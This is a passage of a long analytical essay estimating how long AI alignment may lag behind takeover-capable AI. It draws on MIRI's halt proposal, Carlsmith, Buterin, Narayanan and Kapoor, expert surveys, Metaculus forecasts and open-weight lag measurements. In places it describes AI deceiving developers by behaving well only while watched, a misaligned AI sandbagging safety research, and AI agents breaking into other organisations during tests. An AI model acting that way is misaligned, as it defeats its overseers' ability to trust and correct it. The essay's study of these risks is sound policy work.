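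The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and publishing its perplexity scores let competitors compare its progress with their own. Anthropic's next model will be at least six weeks late. These sacrifices make it unlikely that the warnings are only advertising. They are weaker evidence about the length of the gap, since a company might accept a six-week delay whether it thought alignment needed one more year or twenty.

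Outside evaluators could make the companies' claims easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with them. Mowshowitz says the access so far falls short of that promise, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who can't see how a company trains its models will struggle to judge whether the safety work is keeping up.

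Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why the company would be able to tell if that were the case.

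## Arguments for a very long gap and for no gap

Amodei's extra year or two falls between two more extreme positions. Some researchers think alignment could take decades, while others think safety doesn't depend on a finished solution.

### Yudkowsky's two years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects companies to build AI that kills everyone before anyone knows how to align it. He thinks a careful developer would lose the race to careless ones, and two numbers he published five years apart help explain his view.

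In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines two projects with the same ideas about how to build AI and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky thinks the careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By this estimate, it would take at least 18 months if the careless project took one year, and at least two extra years if the careless project took four years or more.

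His reasons come mostly from ordinary engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it doesn't explode. A careful AI project would have to build tools to monitor the AI, wait for people to approve its major actions and stop to investigate surprises that a careless project would just patch. Nobody knows in advance which part will fail, so the project would have to over-engineer every part.

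In *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five rivals will be able to do it too, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms.

Suppose a careless project takes at least four years, and the leader could now finish one but chooses to be careful, which takes at least two more years. By then, five others could build the careless version. If they gain that ability at even intervals, they accumulate four actor-years of exposure before the leader finishes. At the invented hazard rate of 0.02 per actor-year used earlier, the risk is about 8 percent. At the 0.31 implied by Gan's model, it is about 71 percent. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the second figure, since he expects at least one of the five to go ahead.

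Yudkowsky concludes that even a leader that finishes in time must use its aligned AI for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AI. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. An AI capable of such an act would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

The combined argument depends on how long the careless project takes. If AI does most of the research and building superintelligence carelessly takes only a year, the minimum safety delay is six months, and only one rival would have caught up if rivals were spaced at the same even intervals. A leader five years ahead could also work on safety for two years and still be three years ahead.

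### Why the work might take decades

The two years cover only the extra care, and Yudkowsky says alignment could take that much longer in practice even if it were easy in theory. He doesn't think it is easy. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that actually work. Without it, he thinks finding those ideas would take about a century, even if researchers could try again after every failure.

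Below some level of capability, a misaligned AI does limited damage and researchers can learn from it. Above that level, Yudkowsky argues, they can't try again after a serious mistake because it would kill them, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Tests on weaker models help only if the same methods still work on AI capable of takeover. Some problems may not appear until AI reaches that level, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after deception does.

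Yudkowsky would accept an AI that can carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting that standard, and that getting the risk below 5 percent would then take only slightly more effort. Unlike the reviewer of McAleese's essay, he doesn't expect the last few percentage points of risk to take the longest to remove, so if he is right, a laxer safety standard would hardly shorten the wait.

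Hiring more people may not shorten the wait much either. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, illustrates this with a toy example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, whatever the budget. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years means it arrives a year before the research is finished.

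These figures are for human researchers, though. An AI that worked 20 times as fast would do 25 years of thinking in 15 months, although experiments might not speed up as much. The necessary insights could also come early by luck. If an insight takes 20 years on average and is equally likely to come at any time, it has about a 22 percent chance of coming within five years. If alignment needs four such insights, and they are independent, the chance of getting them all within five years is about 0.2 percent.

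### MIRI's proposed halt

Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIRI thinks a halt could work. This halt resembles the indefinite halt of Plan S and could last for decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 operations and that limit would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

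The coalition would also ban research into better algorithms for general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a long halt would fail without such a ban. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a training run that needs 60,000 chips today would need only one chip ten years from now, and inspectors can't watch every computer. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make a ban easier to enforce.

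They accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but say it might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last a long time but that governments can end early if things go well. Possible conditions for ending it include a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Even if somebody found a solution in the third year, the coalition would need several more years to trust it, so the halt could last much longer than the search.

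A partial halt would gain far less time. If the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The main objection to halting for so long is that AI could do much of the alignment research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned. Scher and colleagues say this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to do the research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but the halt is meant to postpone building them. People would also need to know that the AIs were aligned, or that they could get honest work out of misaligned ones.

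### What a few years could buy

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing here in a personal capacity, agrees that humanity might need more time in order to survive. But he doubts that governments could hold AI back for decades.

He worries most that a secret project would keep improving its algorithms. He uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow with fewer people and chips, though AI that automates research could speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years. He also expects the early years to be the most valuable for alignment, because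 researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

A pause of a few years may be shorter than ideal. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. As in McAleese's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work reduces AI risk by more than this. If AI risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the best wait is about eight years. If it falls each year by 2 percent of what remains, the best wait is over a century. On these assumptions, the limit on the pause is how long governments can sustain it.

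Rival countries may have more reason to try slowing down together than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, a country expects a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Racing lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is also racing, but raises it by 40 if the rival is holding back. Each country can therefore have good reason to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, even if nobody can punish cheating.

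Restarting development may be harder than stopping it. To approve the next model, international inspectors would have to see how it was trained, and some might work for a rival. Any methods they leaked would help secret projects, which would shorten the pause. Governments could avoid this by sharing everything, but the leading country would have to give up its lead. Carlsmith also fears that a body strong enough to enforce a pause on great powers might abuse its power.

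Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed preparing for a shorter pause. In *d/acc* (2025), he says that if liability laws weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt only their own. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he repeated in December 2025 that preparing this "pause button" would be more effective than just slowing down immediately.

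Buterin values such a short pause because he thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which would make two years worth two hundred. This is a rule of thumb, but such an increase in effort isn't absurd, since in Lifland's comparison safety researchers do about 800 times as much work per year under Plan A as under Plan D. If the work is like Soares's toy example, though, even a wartime effort would leave the 25-year pieces unfinished. The cut would also take chips away from safety researchers and any AI helping them. And if Carlsmith's figure for algorithmic progress still held, that progress would make up for a 90 percent cut in a little over two years, so the pause could hardly last longer than Buterin suggests.

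Buterin would wait for warning signs before cutting the world's available computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Buterin's cut would partly limit both, but a dangerous model could still run on the remaining 1 to 10 percent of computing power.

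In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said that perhaps a year remained to act. That is a deadline for starting, so it can't be compared with the length of a pause or of the alignment gap. Someone who agrees with Hinton could think that alignment will take two more years or fifty.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect its effects to spread over decades. They want society to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of waiting for a finished alignment solution. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risk as "we have work to do but we're on track".

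Their timeline separates AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) used the same distinction to introduce a talk by Narayanan. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. A developer creates a new language model, somebody builds a better legal research tool with it, and then law firms have to be persuaded to use the tool. Even if models improve every month, law firms may take years to change. Prospect reports two of the pair's other examples. Hospital systems meant to predict sepsis often fail in real use, and self-driving cars have taken longer than expected because many unusual situations arise on the road.

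*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore resemble past technologies. A more specific problem is that slow adoption doesn't stop AI agents inside a company from breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents and Claude broke into other organisations during tests, without customers having to adopt them first. These attacks were far from a takeover.

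Kapoor and Narayanan use slow adoption to predict what will happen to jobs, but they point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that criminals don't have to wait for slow institutions. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on what people do to strengthen the defence.

They think restricting access to dangerous capabilities would gain a few months at most, and that governments would need ever harsher controls to achieve even that. The precedent they prefer is cybersecurity. Automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding security flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they could examine their own systems more closely. The transition to an internet full of attacks was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could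 bring down major shopping sites.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the AI transition to be smooth. They say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They would pay experts to find security flaws and use AI to test the defences of organisations that can't afford their own security teams. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. They admit that the US government has done little of this, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies.

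On this view, there is no single date when AI becomes safe, but there are many smaller gaps. A hospital, for example, is vulnerable from the day attackers get a new hacking tool until somebody fixes its systems. If attackers get the tool in months and the fix takes years, the danger lasts years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee.

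Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They accept that people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect AI to be able to attack those systems before the repairs are finished. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. Resilience would then fail to protect people even if it worked against dozens of other threats.

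### Alignment one generation at a time

Someone can take the risk of takeover seriously and still deny that alignment has a single completion date. Carlsmith doubts that one long pause will solve the problem once and for all. He would prefer a system like the companies' scaling policies, in which developers must show at each new level of capability that the next model is safe enough to build. The standard could also change. If secret projects were catching up, regulators might reasonably approve a model they would have rejected a year earlier.

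The delay can still add up to years. If each of the ten generations between now and superintelligence needs an extra six months of safety work, superintelligence arrives five years later. But no generation is ever five years ahead of the safety work. The alignment gap as defined at the start would be zero if every approval were correct, because nobody would build takeover-capable AI before it could be aligned.

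Yudkowsky objects that one of those generations will be the first that could take over, and that developers will have tested their methods only on models that couldn't. Smaller steps make each model more like the last, but they don't remove that threshold. Carlsmith's system also works only if everyone obeys it, or if the developers who obey it stay far enough ahead of those who don't.

### Why the estimates differ so much

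Much of the disagreement is about whether people can see and correct AI's failures. If an AI can hide its faults, as Kokotajlo fears, people may be unable to tell whether the gap has closed. The track record MIRI wants before lifting a halt would then be weaker evidence, because an AI that behaves well only while people are watching could produce the same record.

Using AI labour to speed up safety work helps only if people can trust the results. A misaligned AI might do the research badly on purpose, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, and checking its work at human speed could use up most of the time saved.

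People also disagree about whether a single failure would be fatal. Suppose each of ten generations of AI has a 5 percent chance of a serious alignment failure. The chance of at least one failure is then about 40 percent. If the first failure kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, that is also the chance of extinction. If society can recover, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to from most harms, developers learn from each failure what to fix.

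## Surveys and forecasting panels

The estimates so far come from a few dozen people, most of whom work in AI or AI safety. Surveys reach thousands, but they mostly ask when powerful AI will arrive and how bad it might be, and almost never ask how long alignment will take. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if everyone carries on as usual. Those ratings may help governments decide which risks to work on, but they don't show how long the work will take.

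No large survey seems to have asked how many years separate dangerous AI from reliable alignment or defence. A few have asked closely related questions about how hard alignment is, whether researchers will solve it before general AI arrives, or how the risk depends on the arrival date.

### How hard AI researchers think alignment is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, 15 percent of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of them read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts then asked them whether this is an important problem, how valuable it is to work on today, and how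 hard it is compared with other problems in AI.

Of the respondents, 54 percent called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

"Harder" is difficult to convert into years without knowing how long the other problems will take, which AI researchers have predicted badly. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. According to OpenAI, one of its models was producing groundbreaking mathematics about three years after the survey.

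Two other questions in the survey were more closely related to safety. Only 20 percent of respondents gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices. The median respondent gave an even chance that people could trust at least some leading systems in 2043 to explain their actions accurately. The survey's combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist by 2047.

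Honest explanations may not prevent a takeover, even if they come slightly before the most dangerous AI, as those answers might suggest. One trustworthy system doesn't stop a company from running an untrustworthy one, and takeover may not require AI that is better at every task.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, of whom about 10 percent replied, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier, to 2042. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5 to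 10 percent. Some 72 percent wanted more safety research. On speed, 34 percent would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, and the same share if it progressed more slowly.

The median conceals how far apart the respondents are. A quarter put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

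### Whether alignment will come first

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) describes a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. It asked specialists whether current alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". About 375 people took part in this survey and a companion survey of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. AE Studio later wrote in an open letter that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed thought today's methods would solve the core problem in time.

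"Top" may be an exaggeration, because the survey was anonymous and AE Studio recruited respondents through *Survey for alignment researchers*, an open call on a forum. For each response, the company gave about $40 to alignment organisations. People who thought those organisations urgently needed money had an extra reason to reply.

The alignment researchers also generally didn't expect AGI within five years. Someone who held both views would expect alignment, at its current pace, to take until at least 2029, but could expect it to arrive either one year or fifty years after AGI.

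Metaculus has a similar question: *Will the control problem be solved* before the creation of "weak" AGI? In December 2024, 212 forecasters gave a median probability of 1 percent and a mean of 4.5 percent. These estimates are low even though the control problem is broader than alignment, since it also covers ways of constraining what an AI can do, as Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains.

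Weak AGI is an early deadline, though. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected it in August 2028 and, on a separate question, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. A forecaster who answered 1 percent could still expect people to solve the problem before anyone builds takeover-capable AI.

### From general AI to superintelligence

Forecasters have more often estimated how long it will take to get from human-level AI to something much stronger. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about this step. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters estimated that 20.8 months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. At the time they expected weak AGI in April 2028, which would put the oracle at about the start of 2030.

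AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent. If the chance rises steadily between those points, it reaches 50 percent after about 24 years, roughly fourteen times as long as the Metaculus estimate. The difference is more surprising because the Metaculus estimate starts from weak AGI, a much lower bar than high-level machine intelligence, and so should be the longer of the two.

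The 10 percent estimate has been the same in every survey since 2016, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2061 to 2047 by 2023. Researchers apparently haven't changed their minds about how fast AI will improve after it matches people.

### The expert panel and its record

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition requires AI to beat the top 10 percent of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

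The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Someone with exactly these views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, and that chance would reach 50 percent some years later.

But the panel has underestimated AI progress before. The Institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

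This record is a good reason to distrust 2050 as a date for planning safety work. It doesn't provide a similar correction to estimates of how long that work will take, because there is no comparable record of forecasts about alignment, and if AI has progressed faster than experts expected, it may also help safety researchers sooner than they expected.

The panel's median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed.

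### Risk by arrival date

Two forecasts from 2022 address more directly how much extra time would help. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time* (2022) asks for the risk if AGI arrives in each of five periods. Eli Lifland gave his own figures for the same periods that year and invited others to add theirs.

| AGI arrives | Lifland, 2022 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
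|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 60% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 55% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later (to 2099 on Metaculus) | 45% | 15% |

Metaculus forecasters put the risk 22 percentage points lower if AGI arrives in the 2030s instead of the late 2020s, and Lifland puts it five points lower. The midpoints of those periods are seven and a half years apart, so each year of delay lowers the estimated risk by about 3 points on Metaculus and 0.7 on Lifland's figures. McAleese's estimate of one point a year is between the two.

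Lifland explained why extra years made so little difference. He gave success a 50 percent chance overall, which he split between three scenarios. Ten percentage points came from cases where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so timing hardly matters. Another 20 came from cases where people solve it through hard technical work without much help from governments, which is where he thought extra years helped most. The last 20 came from cases where governments or companies also slow AI down. He wasn't sure whether a later arrival would make such a slowdown more or less likely, and he worried that a later race might include companies that cared less about alignment.

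In his 2026 comparison of plans, lengthening takeoff from one year to six has a much larger effect, 47 points, though the longer takeoff is paired with a vastly larger safety effort. The two forecasts are compatible if Amodei is right that safety research achieves far more once there are models worth studying.

The Metaculus column would be a poor guide to the effect of a pause. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050 because it is difficult to build, AI may also improve slowly after that. But if governments delayed it until then, stockpiled chips could make later progress much faster, as Davidson warns about Plan A.

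These forecasts are also hard to check, because AGI will arrive in at most one of the periods and no one would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. The Metaculus question is due to resolve in 2125.

### How the question and the sample change the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which AI would have a given chance of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years.

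The name of the milestone affected the forecasts even more. Respondents asked when machines could do every occupation gave a 50 percent date of 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date from those asked about every task. In the 2024 survey, the difference was still 56 years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect AI to outperform people at everything and then go unused for generations. They may not, because different people answered the two questions. Grace and colleagues can't explain the difference, but think it could be largely an effect of the wording.

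The questions about extinction have a similar problem. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group was asked only about cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its answer shouldn't be higher. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made it easier to imagine.

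Survey results also depend on who responds. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Its organisers found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, but they couldn't compare respondents' views with those of people who didn't reply. They also think the 2024 survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

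*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential security in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, compared with 10 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which set no deadline. In the discussion, one person worried that memos circulated for the meeting had influenced the answers. Another replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

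These adjustments wouldn't help with a question whose main term has no agreed meaning. "Solved" could mean that a method works on the next model, which might be enough for Bowman's plan, or that experts trust it to work on superintelligence, as MIRI would require. One reader of *Community polls on alignment controversies II* declined to give probabilities because the questions weren't precise enough, and noted that even "post-AGI" could describe the present or a time that never comes. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent of the 103 AI researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews survey said AGI already existed, so for them the deadline in AE Studio's question has already passed.

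The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by asking whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. A survey could likewise ask when most researchers in a named group will agree that someone has solved alignment, which would at least give all respondents the same event to forecast.

### Why the median dates can't be subtracted

Even with perfect definitions, subtracting the median date for dangerous AI from the median date for alignment doesn't usually give the median gap. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely:

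| Scenario | Takeover-capable AI | Reliable alignment | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| Medium AI progress | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years |
| Slow AI progress | 2050 | 2030 | None |

Alignment arrives five years after takeover-capable AI in two of the three scenarios, so the median gap is five years. Subtracting the median dates, 2035 for alignment and 2040 for takeover-capable AI, would wrongly put alignment five years early. The forecaster might believe that researchers will probably need dangerous AI to study before they can align it, but that there is some chance of an early theoretical breakthrough if AI progress is slow.

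The same dates can also be paired differently, with alignment in 2030, 2035 and 2045 for AI that arrives in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date is as likely as before, but alignment is never late. A survey that collected the two dates separately would get the same results from a forecaster who expects a gap and from one who is sure there won't be one.

Using averages doesn't solve the problem. In the table, alignment is more than three years early on average, but only because it is 20 years early in the third scenario. In the first two, it still arrives after dangerous AI.

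The subtraction works if one of the dates is certain, as in McAleese's essay, where he treats the time needed as exactly fifty years. But the dates are probably uncertain and linked. In *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, one respondent argues that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment, or even develop a reliable test for misalignment, independently of AGI. If so, the date for alignment will tend to move with the date for AGI, and a forecast that AGI will come ten years sooner won't necessarily make the gap ten years longer.

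Surveys could avoid the error by asking each person for the gap directly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* directly estimates a different gap, between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that this gap is less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it is less than ten. A survey on alignment could first ask how likely takeover-capable AI is to arrive before anyone can reliably align it, and then how many years the gap would last if that happened.

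## How fast capabilities spread and how long defence takes

People can already measure how fast dangerous capabilities spread and how fast defenders respond, but nobody can yet check forecasts of when alignment will be reliable. These measurements mostly concern misuse. If a capability spreads in six months and the defence takes two years, people are exposed for 18 months.

### The adaptation buffer

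In 2025, Toner argued for adaptation buffers, the periods between a dangerous AI capability first appearing and becoming widely available. The first system with the capability is expensive, so only a few companies can build it, and they usually keep it on their own servers. Costs then fall until smaller developers can build something just as good, and eventually somebody publishes the weights. In the meantime, society can prepare because it knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

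Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. She asked what would happen if a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

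The buffer can start before any system has the capability, as soon as somebody can clearly forecast it. Toner thought the buffer had already started by 2025 for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer just as a slower spread does. If testers foresee a capability six months before it arrives and it then takes six months to spread, society has a year to prepare.

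Toner doesn't claim that this will be enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure might find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. Someone might also discover how to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts possible preparations by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. In one example, a criminal tries to steal a company's secrets by sending its staff deceptive emails written with AI. The company can make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence) and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever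 buys the stolen files (remedy).

Remedies are especially useful when the buffer is short, because many of them don't depend on knowing how the attack will work. A hospital can start preparing today to treat patients for a week without its computers, and that preparation will help whichever flaw an attacker exploits. But remedies can't bring back people who have died, so they do less against an engineered pandemic than against a power cut.

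### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers usually compare an open-weight model with a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, that performs about as well. The lag is the time between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects several of its own such measurements in *Open-weight models*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average in October 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI puts the average at four months, or eight points on the index.

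The reported lag of four months may understate how long open-weight developers need to catch up. The eight-point gap is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and closing it at that pace would take about twice the reported lag. *How far behind are open models* also finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although poor hosting of the open models may account for part of the difference.

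For cyberattacks, the most detailed measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to problems for experts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February.

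UK AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this simulation as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulation has no defenders trying to stop the attack. UK AISI has few such simulations, so it considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also warns against assuming that the lag in cyber capabilities applies to other capabilities.

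The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and found that it matched a closed model from December in general ability but one from February in cyber ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's combined index of cyber tests to compare Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the best closed models.

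| Tester | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the cyber lag is shrinking. They all fall between three and ten months, far less than the two years Yudkowsky allows for five rivals to catch up. But those rivals would need AI capable of takeover, which is far beyond an open-weight model that is good at hacking.

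An open-weight model may still need expensive hardware. Toner allows a couple of years for a capability to reach a gaming chip, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year. Larger computers are also cheap to rent. At advertised prices, a full attempt at UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

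### Falling costs and copying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives an early example of how fast training costs can fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that price. That is a fall of a little over threefold a year, due to both better algorithms and cheaper computing. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

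Published estimates of how fast algorithms alone improve range from about threefold to as much as 60-fold a year. At threefold, a developer with a tenth of the computing power behind the first dangerous model needs about 25 months to match it, much like the secret project in Carlsmith's example. At sixfold the wait is 15 months, at 16-fold ten, and at 60-fold just under seven.

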